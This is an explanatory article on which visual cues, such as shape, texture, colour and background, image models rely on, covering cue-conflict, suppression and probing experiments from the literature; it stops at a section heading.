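# Which visual cues image models rely on, and how training data shapes them

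## What a visual cue is and what it means to rely on one

An image model is a neural network that takes a picture as input and outputs a prediction about it, such as the name of the main object or the distance to each point in the scene. A visual cue is a property of the picture that carries information about the right answer, such as an outline, a surface pattern, a colour, a shadow or a background. Several cues usually point to the same answer, so a correct output doesn't show which of them the network used. This matters because a network that identifies cows by the grass under them will fail on a picture of a cow on sand.

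A network could correctly label a photograph of a brown-and-white cow in a green field by using any one of several cues. The cow's outline is enough to identify it, with its deep body, four legs and long, heavy head. So is its coat, because the short hair is recognisable even in a small cut-out. Colour narrows the choice a good deal, and the grass narrows it too, since most cows in photographs stand on grass. Position in the frame gives a little information, because people tend to photograph cows in the middle with their feet in the lower half, and birds against the sky.

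Papers define shape and texture differently. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, as honeycomb does, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. Shape then has two levels, global (an object's silhouette and overall arrangement) and local (the form of its parts and edges). An iPod and a comic book are both roughly rectangular, so only their local shape distinguishes them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition of texture that includes fine surface detail whether or not it repeats. A single fold of skin on a cow's neck would be texture by this definition and arguably local shape by Kim's. These differences may explain some of the disagreement between experiments on shape and texture.

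### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

To test a network, developers usually split one pool of pictures at random into a training set and a test set. Both sets then share the training distribution, meaning how often objects, surfaces, backgrounds, viewpoints and lighting occur, alone and together. If 95% of the cows in the training set stand on grass, about 95% of those in the test set do too, and the rule "grass, therefore cow" works about as well on both. If two rules give the same output on 99% of the pictures in the pool, their accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point, even if they would classify a cow on a beach differently, and adding more test pictures from the same pool does not raise that limit.

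*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. It could have done so using at least three rules, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). When the researchers broke the link between location and class, performance fell to chance, which showed that the network had used location. The network was fully connected, meaning that every unit received every pixel. According to the paper, the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from using location in this way. The cue a network relies on therefore depends on its architecture as well as its training images.

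Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They call the property behind such a rule a "shortcut feature". Because a property is easier than a rule to trace back to training images, it is more useful here to define a shortcut as a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but fails in conditions where people want the model to work. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on how the model will be used, so grass is a good cue for cows if the model will only be used on images of farms.

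*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) argues that random shuffling makes the problem worse. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, the popular later version, mixed them so that the training and test sets had similar blends of writers, which discarded information about which properties of a digit stay stable from one writer to the next. The paper also gives a hypothetical example of cow pictures from two countries, where 80% of the cows in one set and 90% in the other stand on green pasture. Keeping the sets separate shows that the link between cows and grass varies with the source, but pooling them in equal parts gives a steady 85%, which makes grass look like a dependable cue.

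*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a test of a commercial labelling service, Clarifai, on three real photographs of cows. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also taken by the sea, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow". These examples illustrate the failure but don't measure how common it was in 2018 or is now. The paper later measures the effect on animals in camera-trap pictures.

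### Preference, reliance and decodability

"Which cue does this network use?" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own experiment.

A network's cue preference is the cue that decides its output when two cues point to different answers. Experimenters test it with cue-conflict images, which usually fill the shape of one class with the texture of another. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) used such images to argue that standard networks of the time leaned towards texture. The usual score is shape bias, *s* / (*s* + *t*), where *s* is the number of answers that match the shape and *t* the number that match the texture. This ratio doesn't show how well the network recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as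 one that gets them right 80% and 20% of the time.

A model's reliance on a cue is how much its performance on ordinary images falls when that cue is removed. Experimenters can't remove a cue cleanly, so they suppress it by altering the image to weaken that cue while leaving the others as intact as possible. Blurring weakens texture, cutting the picture into squares and shuffling them breaks up shape, and converting to grey removes colour. Burgert and colleagues argue for this kind of test because a model shown an artificial image with conflicting cues may follow one merely because it is more salient in that image. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) answer in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that suppression is also confounded. Accuracy may fall sharply because the model relies strongly on the suppressed cue, or because that alteration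 did more damage to the image than others did.

Information is decodable if a small added model, called a probe, can predict it from a network's internal features, whether or not the network uses that information. To test this, the experimenter freezes the network, records one layer's activations on a set of images, and trains the probe to predict, for example, the object's colour from those activations alone.

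An invented network shows how much the three answers can differ. It classifies photographs as cow or camel, and half the photographs show each animal. It extracts three features. The texture feature *t* and the shape feature *s* are each +1 for cow, −1 for camel, and 0 where the photograph does not show them. The third feature records the colour of the coat. The output depends only on the sum 3*t* + 2*s*. It is cow if the sum is positive, camel if it is negative, and either with equal probability if it is zero. Every photograph shows the animal's shape, but only 60% are close enough to show the texture of its coat.

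This network is always right on ordinary photographs. For a close-up with a cow's outline and a camel's coat, the sum is −3 + 2 = −1, so the output is "camel". The output follows texture in every such conflict, so shape bias is 0%. If texture is removed from the ordinary photographs, the sum becomes 2*s*, which always has the right sign, and accuracy stays at 100%. If shape is removed instead, the network still classifies the close-ups correctly from texture but guesses on the remaining 40%, so accuracy falls to 60% + 20% = 80%. The network therefore appears to rely on texture in the conflict test but on shape in the removal test. A probe can also read coat colour from the features without error, even though colour is not part of the sum and making a picture grey doesn't change the output.

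The result for texture is also somewhat misleading. Removing texture leaves accuracy unchanged only because the model can still use shape. When both are removed, accuracy is 50%. Removing one cue at a time therefore understates the importance of any cue that has a backup, and most cues in photographs of real animals have one.

Real networks show a similar split between the information they contain and the information they use. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Hermann, Chen and Kornblith examined AlexNet, an early convolutional network. On conflict images, their version gave the texture class 32.1% of the time and the shape class 19.3%, a shape bias of 37.5%. Yet a probe on its convolutional features identified the shape correctly in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%, where guessing would give 6.25%. Accuracy for shape then dropped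 in the layers that turn features into a label, which suggests that shape information was present and that the final stage discarded much of it. In *Shape or Texture* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues also object to drawing conclusions from the final output alone; they found most of the shape information in the last few layers of a convolutional network. These networks are old, but the distinction still applies. Newer studies disagree about which cue networks rely on. Burgert and colleagues find that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, while Jiang and colleagues, after matching the damage done by each alteration, find that they depend more on texture.

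Probe scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed networks that had received no training. In one of their datasets, each image shows a large letter made of small copies of another letter. A probe on an untrained AlexNet could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In a second dataset, a probe on an untrained network could identify colour perfectly. When they trained networks to classify by one property, the irrelevant properties became harder to decode but stayed above chance. A high probe score alone therefore doesn't show that training put the information there, or that the output depends on it.

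### The kinds of model

A convolutional neural network (CNN) computes features from small neighbourhoods of pixels and combines them, layer by layer, into features of larger regions. AlexNet and the later, deeper ResNet-50 are both CNNs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets all of them exchange information, so distant parts of an outline can influence each other from the first layer.

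Other names describe what a network learned from. CLIP is an image-text model, trained to match pictures with their captions. DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images without labels. It does this largely by learning to produce matching features for different crops of the same picture. A monocular depth estimator uses a single image to predict how far away each point in the scene is. Depth Anything V2, a widely used depth estimator, starts from DINOv2's features.

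These differences affect which tests are possible. DINOv2 outputs features, not class names, so it has no cue preference in object recognition until someone trains a classifier on those features. The resulting preference belongs to the model and classifier together, and part of it may come from the images used to train the classifier.

### Pictorial cues to distance

A single photograph does not determine distance, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cover the same pixels. A depth estimator has to infer distance from pictorial cues, most of which painters have long used on purpose. *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that probes 20 vision models, covers the first six cues below but not haze.

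| Cue | What the picture shows | Where it misleads or runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Height in the image | Things standing on the ground are farther away the closer their base is to the horizon | Birds, lamps, anything off the ground |
| Familiar size | An object of known size looks smaller at a distance | Calves, toys, unfamiliar objects |
| Occlusion | The nearer object hides part of the farther one | Gives the order, not the distance |
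| Perspective | Parallel lines converge towards a vanishing point | Scenes without parallel lines |
| Texture gradient | A surface pattern looks finer and denser farther away | Surfaces whose pattern itself changes |
| Shading and shadow | Brightness varies with a surface's orientation to the light; a cast shadow shows where an object stands | Unknown light direction, painted surfaces |
| Haze | Air lowers contrast and pulls colours towards that of the sky | Indoor scenes, very clear days |

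Shading and shadow are in the same row but are separate sources of information. The DepthCues task requires matching shadows to objects, so it doesn't test shading across a curved surface.

In a photograph of a herd, the farthest cow stands highest in the frame, looks smallest, is most likely to have another cow in front of it, and may be a little paler. A depth estimator could use any of these cues to place that cow correctly, so its accuracy doesn't show which ones it used, just as accuracy didn't for the label "cow". Danier and colleagues faced this problem when they built their texture-gradient task from pictures of a tilted plane. The upper part of the plane was always farther away, so they flipped the pictures at random to stop a probe from solving the task by position.

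### The kinds of training image

Web photographs are pictures that people took, chose and put online. ImageNet, the labelled collection used to train or test most of the networks in this field, consists of web photographs, so "ImageNet" and "web images" differ only in size and in how the pictures were selected. Beery and colleagues note that such collections reflect a photographer's bias towards well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject in the centre.

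First-person images are frames from a camera worn on the head or chest during some activity. They are uncomposed, with hands in the way, objects seen from above or half out of frame, and the same few rooms recurring for hours. Synthetic images are made by computer in one of two ways. A graphics program renders a scene from a three-dimensional description, so it can also supply the exact distance of every pixel. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion is trained on existing pictures, mostly web photographs, and can reproduce their regularities as well as add its own errors.

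### The order of an investigation

To find out which cues a model relies on, an investigator first lists the candidate cues for the task, including dull ones such as position and background. The investigator then tests each candidate, using a conflict test to measure preference, a suppression test to measure reliance, or a probe to measure decodability.

Testing a model against a list of known cues misses any cue that nobody thought to list, so researchers also have to search for unknown ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital from cues such as a metal token visible on the scan, which few radiologists would have thought to list, and it based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

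Once tests reveal a cue, the investigator counts how often it appears in the training images with and without the label the model associates with it, ideally for each source separately and before any shuffling. The last step is to change the data or the training so that the model stops using the cue, then check whether the model fails less often in the conditions where people want to use it.

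## Setting shape against texture

The most widely used test of cue preference, the cue-conflict test from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, shows a network pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Researchers still score new models on its images. The score is easy to compute, but faults in the images and in the scoring make it hard to interpret.

### How the test works

The researchers began with two sets of pictures, one for shapes and one for textures. Both covered the same 16 everyday classes, made up of five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). The shape set had 160 pictures, ten per class, each showing a single object on a white background. The texture set had 48 pictures, three per class. Animal textures were typically close-ups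 of skin or fur that filled the frame. Bottles have no such surface pattern, so the researchers used photographs of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of the CNNs in the study classified correctly.

They combined the pictures by style transfer, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step until a trained CNN's responses to it meet two conditions. At each position, the CNN's features should resemble those for the object photograph, which preserves the layout. Across the whole image, the correlations between features should match those for the texture picture. For features *i* and *j*, the correlation is the sum over all positions *p* of *F*ᵢ(*p*) × *F*ⱼ(*p*), where *F*ᵢ(*p*) is the strength of feature *i* at *p*. The sum discards position, so matching it copies the surface pattern but not its arrangement.

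The two sets allowed 160 × 48 = 7,680 combinations. The researchers made five images for each of the 16 × 16 pairs of classes, or 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, both cues came from the same class, for example a bicycle with bicycle texture. They excluded those 80, so the scores are based on 1,200 images.

An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, many of them more specific than the 16 classes. The researchers mapped the labels onto the classes using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so "tabby cat" counts as "cat". The network's answer is the highest-scoring of the 16 classes. If a network gives *s* shape answers and *t* texture answers, its shape bias is *s* / (*s* + *t*), which excludes answers that match neither cue.

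Ten people saw the same images for 200 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral between shape and texture. The participants' shape bias was 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and its top prediction for the cat in elephant skin was "Indian elephant". Among the three older CNNs in the study, VGG-16 scored 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

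The researchers had also tried simpler ways than style transfer to separate shape from texture. CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes and line drawings, which contain little or no texture. But the networks may have failed because such pictures look nothing like the photographs they were trained on. Stylised images are closer to photographs. In a control experiment, the researchers filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still relied mainly on shape, but the CNNs' bias towards texture was weaker than with stylised images.

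Small differences between published scores mean little. AlexNet scored 42.9% in the original study, 37.5% in the version that Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested, and 26% in Kim and colleagues (2026), probably because the three groups used different trained copies of the network.

### What later models score

Much larger networks score far higher on shape bias. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) described ViT-22B, a vision transformer more than five times the size of the largest comparable one before it. The paper reported that the model's balance of shape and texture was the closest yet to that of people. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) gives its shape bias as 87%, compared with 42% for a much smaller vision transformer trained on a larger edition of ImageNet. The two models differ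 in both size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show which raised the score.

Jaini and colleagues also turned image generators into classifiers. Two of their generators, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures with a written description as a guide. To classify an image *x*, the researchers add noise to it and have the model restore it once for each class, with the description "A bad photo of a cat", then "a dog", and so on. The chosen class is the one whose restoration lies closest to the original. In symbols, it is the class *y* that minimises the average of

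*w*ₜ ‖*x* − *x̃*(*x*ₜ, *y*, *t*)‖²,

where *x*ₜ is the image with noise level *t*, *x̃* is the restored version and *w*ₜ is a weight for that noise level. Imagen reached a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93%, and Parti, a generator of a different design, 92%. Individual people ranged from 92% to 99%.

The cause may be training on noisy images. Noise hides fine detail before it hides outlines, so a model that learns from noisy images learns to depend on coarse structure. To test this, the researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on noisy photographs, and its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they added noise to the test images too, shape bias reached 78%, but average accuracy across 17 difficult test sets fell from 56% to 43%. Imagen also worked on images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes much of the texture. Low resolution can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion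 worked at 512 × 512.

CLIP's measured shape bias also depends on the captions used in the test. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class whose caption fits it best. On the same images, the same network had a shape bias of 80% with one caption per class and 57% with the usual 80 captions per class. The generators also had one caption per class, so 80% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs.

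A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model so users can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed such models the conflict images and asked which of 16 lettered options best described each. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average rose only slightly, from 61.6% to 63.9%.

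The paper's figures give little support to its suggestion that language itself moves these models towards shape. The researchers compared 11 vision-language models with the encoders inside them, using each encoder as a classifier on its own. Five of the full models had a higher shape bias than their encoder and six had a lower one, and the average difference was almost zero. Only four of the differences were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model therefore changes some answers but doesn't consistently push them towards shape or texture.

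Prompts can change how much these models rely on shape. Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also used a language model to search for more effective prompts. These prompts moved shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72%, with little effect on how often the answer matched one of the two cues. Requests for texture generally had more effect than requests for shape. The search tuned its prompts on the test images themselves, so users should not expect the same range from their own prompts. Instructions also have a limited effect on people. In the original study, participants told to ignore shape and report texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

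The models in that study include GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which newer systems have since replaced. Measurements from 2026 cover different kinds of model. Kim and colleagues ran the original images through networks trained only on ImageNet, and most still preferred texture. They also tested OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, by training a simple classifier on its frozen features. Two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard encoders favour texture on conflict images built from TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, and that training with language guidance shifts them towards shape.

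| Model | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a CNN | 17% | *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* |
| ResNet-50, a CNN | 22% | *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* |
| CMT-B, a transformer with convolutions | 30% | Kim and colleagues |
| ViT-L, trained on a larger ImageNet | 42% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Inception v3, a CNN | 50% | Kim and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
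| CLIP, 80 captions or one caption per class | 57% or 80% | Jaini and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87% | Jaini and colleagues |
| Parti, Stable Diffusion, Imagen | 92%, 93%, 99% | Jaini and colleagues |
| People | 96% | *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* |

### Faults in the images

Style transfer doesn't separate shape from texture cleanly. The texture image for "bottle" shows many bottles, so it contains their outlines, and style transfer can copy parts of those outlines into the new image. A network that answers "bottle" may have recognised part of a bottle's shape, but the test counts this as a texture answer. Kim and colleagues looked for this leakage by comparing networks' scores for each class on the stylised cues with their scores on silhouettes and edge drawings. If the separation were clean, scores for the texture cue would be unrelated to scores for either kind of drawing,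 but they found a noticeable correlation. Scores for the shape cue correlated with scores for edge drawings but not for silhouettes, which suggests that the stylised images convey local shape better than global shape.

Burgert and colleagues add that the texture cue includes colour and covers the background as well as the object. CNNs pool evidence across the whole image, so a texture that fills the frame has an advantage over a shape that occupies only part of it. In the control with filled silhouettes, the texture stopped at the object's edge and the CNNs preferred it less strongly, which fits this explanation. Those images also differ from the stylised ones in other ways, so the result is only suggestive.

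The two cues also differ in strength, by an amount that varies from image to image. In one example from Kim and colleagues, an elephant texture hides the shape of a keyboard almost completely. Some textures are weak cues because they resemble those of other classes, as the smooth metal of a car resembles that of a boat. To measure this imbalance, the researchers asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of conflict images. Participants named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

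They also disagreed with one another about the texture. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond chance as (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. For the conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. For the replacement images that the same researchers made, it was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

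This comparison somewhat favours the new images, because each contains a single cue, while a conflict image deliberately contains two that interfere with each other. The classes also differ, and 66 people rated the new set. Still, a kappa of 0.29 means that people often can't identify the texture, and a preference between two cues means little when one of them is unrecognisable.

Differences in recognition rates probably also inflate the human score of 96%. Suppose that a person recognises the shape in 78% of images and the texture in 42%, independently, and chooses at random when both are recognisable. Shape answers then make up 0.78 × 0.58 + ½ × 0.78 × 0.42 = 62% of all trials, and texture answers make up 0.22 × 0.42 + ½ × 0.78 × 0.42 = 26%. That gives a shape bias of about 71% with no preference for shape. The measured 96% is well above this, so people probably do prefer shape, but less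 strongly than that score suggests. Burgert and colleagues also point out that the icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn attention to shape.

People and CNNs were tested on the same images, though, so flaws in the images can't easily explain why their responses differ so much. The test is better evidence of that difference than of how much CNNs depend on texture in ordinary photographs.

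### Faults in the scoring

The test makes a network that can give 1,000 different answers choose from 16 classes. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a network's first answer for a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbits are not among the 16 classes, so the test records "cat" and may count this as recognising a cat's shape. Across the ImageNet-trained CNNs they tested, 4% of unrestricted answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture. Restricting the answers to the 16 classes raised these figures to 20% and 30%.

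How much the restriction to 16 classes changes shape bias depends on the network. For an ordinary ResNet-50, shape bias rises only from just under 20% to 22%. The restriction matters more for networks that have had adversarial training, which uses images with tiny alterations designed to make the network fail. The network trained with the strongest alterations in the comparison had a shape bias of 90% without the restriction and 74% with it. One argument for keeping the 16 classes is that the human participants had to choose from them too.

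The more serious fault is that the ratio hides how often a network recognises either cue, as the earlier comparison of 80% and 20% with 8% and 2% showed. Over the 1,200 conflict images, those accuracies give:

| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A: 80% and 20% | 960 | 240 | 0 | 960 / 1,200 = 80% |
| Network B: 8% and 2% | 96 | 24 | 1,080 | 96 / 120 = 80% |

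Network B fails on nine images out of ten, so its score is calculated from only the remaining 120. Shape bias can also rise when neither accuracy has improved. A network that gets 20% of shapes and 20% of textures right has a shape bias of 50%. If further training leaves shape at 20% and lowers texture to 5%, shape bias rises to 80%, although the network has only become worse at recognising textures. Shape bias should therefore be reported with the two accuracies behind it. Gavrikov and colleagues recognised this problem and checked that their prompts had not lowered the total of the two.

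Kim and colleagues compressed ResNets by storing them at lower and lower numerical precision, from 32 bits down to 2. Shape bias rose as the networks became less accurate, so anyone who measured only shape bias would think the networks had improved.

### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement, REFINED-BIAS, with new images and a new score. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. They collected 300 photographs per class, 6,000 in all. For a shape class, they cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture class, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them into a new picture.

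The score takes account of how high the right label ranks among all the labels the network can give. If the right label has rank *r*ᵢ for image *i*, the network's sensitivity to a cue is the mean of the reciprocal ranks over the *N* images for that cue:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*_N).

Suppose a network sees four shape images and ranks the right label 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44. For four texture images the ranks are 1st, 1st, 5th and 10th, so its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.575. Plain accuracy would be 25% and 50%, and would score a label ranked 2nd the same as one ranked 100th. Alongside the sensitivities, REFINED-BIAS reports two ratios, a shape preference of 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.575) = 0.43 and a texture preference of 0.57.

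On the original conflict images, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.77. On REFINED-BIAS it is 0.49, almost an even split. (The sensitivities in the paper, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, would give 0.50.) But the two figures measure different things. No image in the new set contains a conflict, so REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, and its "preference" compares the two results. A network could recognise both cues equally well alone and still follow texture whenever they disagree. The 0.49 is therefore compatible with the finding that ResNet-50 usually follows texture in a conflict, but it is evidence against the stronger claim that the network can hardly use shape.

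To check their test, Kim and colleagues applied it to 32 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. One was a baseline, and the other 31 each used one of five kinds of training. The researchers stated in advance which kinds should increase shape preference, then tested whether each group differed from the baseline. The last column of the table gives the results of repeating the test with classes that have no single dominant cue.

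| Training | Networks | Expected shift | Original conflict images | REFINED-BIAS | REFINED-BIAS, ambiguous classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylised or other conflicting images that reward shape | 3 | To shape | None (*p* = 0.18) | To shape (*p* = 0.018) | None (*p* = 0.92) |
| Matching altered versions of a picture, without labels | 3 | To shape | None (*p* = 0.68) | To shape (*p* = 0.009) | None (*p* = 0.71) |
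| Distorted texture | 5 | To shape | To shape (*p* = 0.003) | To shape (*p* = 0.010) | None (*p* = 0.13) |
| Blended or partly masked pictures | 8 | To shape | To texture (*p* < 0.001) | To shape (*p* = 0.002) | None (*p* = 0.07) |
| Adversarial | 12 | None | To shape (*p* < 0.001) | None (*p* = 0.49) | Significant (*p* = 0.006) |

REFINED-BIAS matches all five expectations, and the original images match one. Individual networks show why it is useful to measure shape and texture sensitivity separately. One network trained on blended pictures has a shape sensitivity of 0.85 and a texture sensitivity of 0.68, both well above the baseline, yet its shape bias on the conflict images is 20%, slightly below the baseline's 22%. The network given the most heavily altered adversarial training has a shape bias of 74%, but its sensitivities are 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture, both below the baseline,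 so its high shape bias does not mean that it recognises shapes well.

The validation is weaker than the table suggests because it treats the researchers' expectations as the correct answers. Whether adversarial training makes a network prefer shape is an open question, so a test that finds no effect matches their expectation, not an established fact. Two of the groups contain only three networks, so the original images may have missed a real effect there. All three networks trained on conflicting images did score above the baseline on the original images. Training on distorted pictures may also help a network cope with unfamiliar pictures in general. White contours on a black background are unfamiliar to any network trained on photographs, and REFINED-BIAS would count that general improvement as greater sensitivity to shape.

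The choice of classes is a larger problem. With ambiguous classes, all the expected shifts towards shape disappear and adversarial training has a significant effect. Kim and colleagues conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. Alternatively, their findings may hold for hourglasses and cheetahs but not for cats or chairs, which have both a useful shape and a useful surface. The test also measures shape on one set of classes and texture on another, so a network that recognises cheetahs better than hourglasses will appear to rely more on texture. The researchers did show that the images need not be checked by hand, because an automatically generated version gave similar results.

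They also point out that a near-even score for ResNet-50 fits the suppression results of Burgert and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues dispute.

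## Removing one cue and measuring the loss

Suppression tests on ordinary photographs have not settled whether CNNs depend more on local shape or on texture. Much of the disagreement between Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. comes from how each study altered its images.

### How a suppression test works

The experimenter first chooses an operator for each cue, a fixed procedure that alters an image. Burgert and colleagues suppress shape by shuffling squares of the picture (patch shuffling). In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 × 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels across, which can hold a whole head or wheel, so shuffling them mainly disrupts global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels across and breaks up the parts as well, so they use it to suppress local shape. To suppress texture, they use a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, weighted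 towards those of similar colour. This smooths the hairs of a cow's coat but keeps the strong edge between the cow and the sky. To suppress colour, they convert the picture to grey.

Next, the experimenter checks what each operator removed. Burgert and colleagues measured texture by local variance (how much brightness varies within small windows) and high-frequency energy (the share of fine detail). They measured shape by edge similarity and gradient correlation, which compare the edges of the altered image with those of the original at the same positions. A score of 1 means no measured loss.

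| Operator | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Patch shuffling, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Each operator mostly affects its intended cue, but shuffling has the stronger effect. By these measures, it removes about four-fifths of the shape, while the bilateral filter removes about half of the texture. The perfect texture scores for shuffling should be read with some caution, because shuffling creates new edges where unrelated squares meet, and the formulas cap both texture scores at 1, which hides any detail those edges add.

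The last step is to compute retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. A network that falls from 95% to 76% retains 80% of its accuracy. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues also subtract the accuracy of guessing from both figures before dividing, so a network reduced to guessing scores 0.

### What people and networks lose

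Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of the 16 classes in the cue-conflict test. Twenty people saw them for 200 milliseconds each, as in that test, and then clicked on a class name or on "not clear". Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a shuffled photograph from having seen the original. The team also ran networks on the same images and counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right class a probability above 0.5.

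| Retained accuracy | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 loses far more accuracy from shuffling small squares than from texture filtering. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent bias towards texture and rely predominantly on local shape. People also lose the most accuracy when local shape is removed, but much less than the standard network does. CLIP's results are the closest to people's in all four conditions.

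The two ResNet-50s share an architecture, so the difference between them comes from training. The modern version trained for longer, on more heavily altered pictures. Some of those alterations resemble the test. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another, which produces straight seams much like those in a shuffled picture. The modern network may depend less on local shape, or it may simply have learned to tolerate seams. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap. Modern training also doesn't always help. EfficientNet, a CNN with an elaborate training recipe, retains only 24% when local shape is removed, while a plain vision transformer retains 64%, about the same as the modern ResNet-50.

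Several features of the design could have exaggerated the result for local shape, but none of those that the researchers checked reverses the order:

- **The 0.5 threshold.** A network that still ranks the right class first but with less confidence counts as wrong. Accepting the top-ranked class raises the standard ResNet-50's figure for local shape from 28% to 36%, and its figure for texture from 80% to 84%.
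- **The choice of photographs.** Most of the 800 were those on which a ResNet-50 was most confident, so they probably show its preferred cues unusually clearly. In a separate analysis across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average retained accuracy was 62% with texture suppressed and 24% with local shape suppressed. Local shape mattered more in 88% of classes. The exceptions included corn, zebra and stone wall.
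- **Backup cues.** When the researchers removed two cues at once from photographs, which left fewer substitutes, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.
- **False edges.** The researchers took the seams from shuffled pictures and drew them on unshuffled ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on pictures with added seams and 7% on fully shuffled ones. With a 4 × 4 grid, the scores were 81% and 55%.

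The seams alone therefore produce roughly a third to a half of the loss from shuffling. If they caused half of the loss with the 6 × 6 grid, the other half would be about 36 points, still more than the 20 points lost to the bilateral filter. But a 6 × 6 shuffle also destroys global shape and mixes object and background pieces, so the loss does not come only from disrupting local shape.

### Matching the damage

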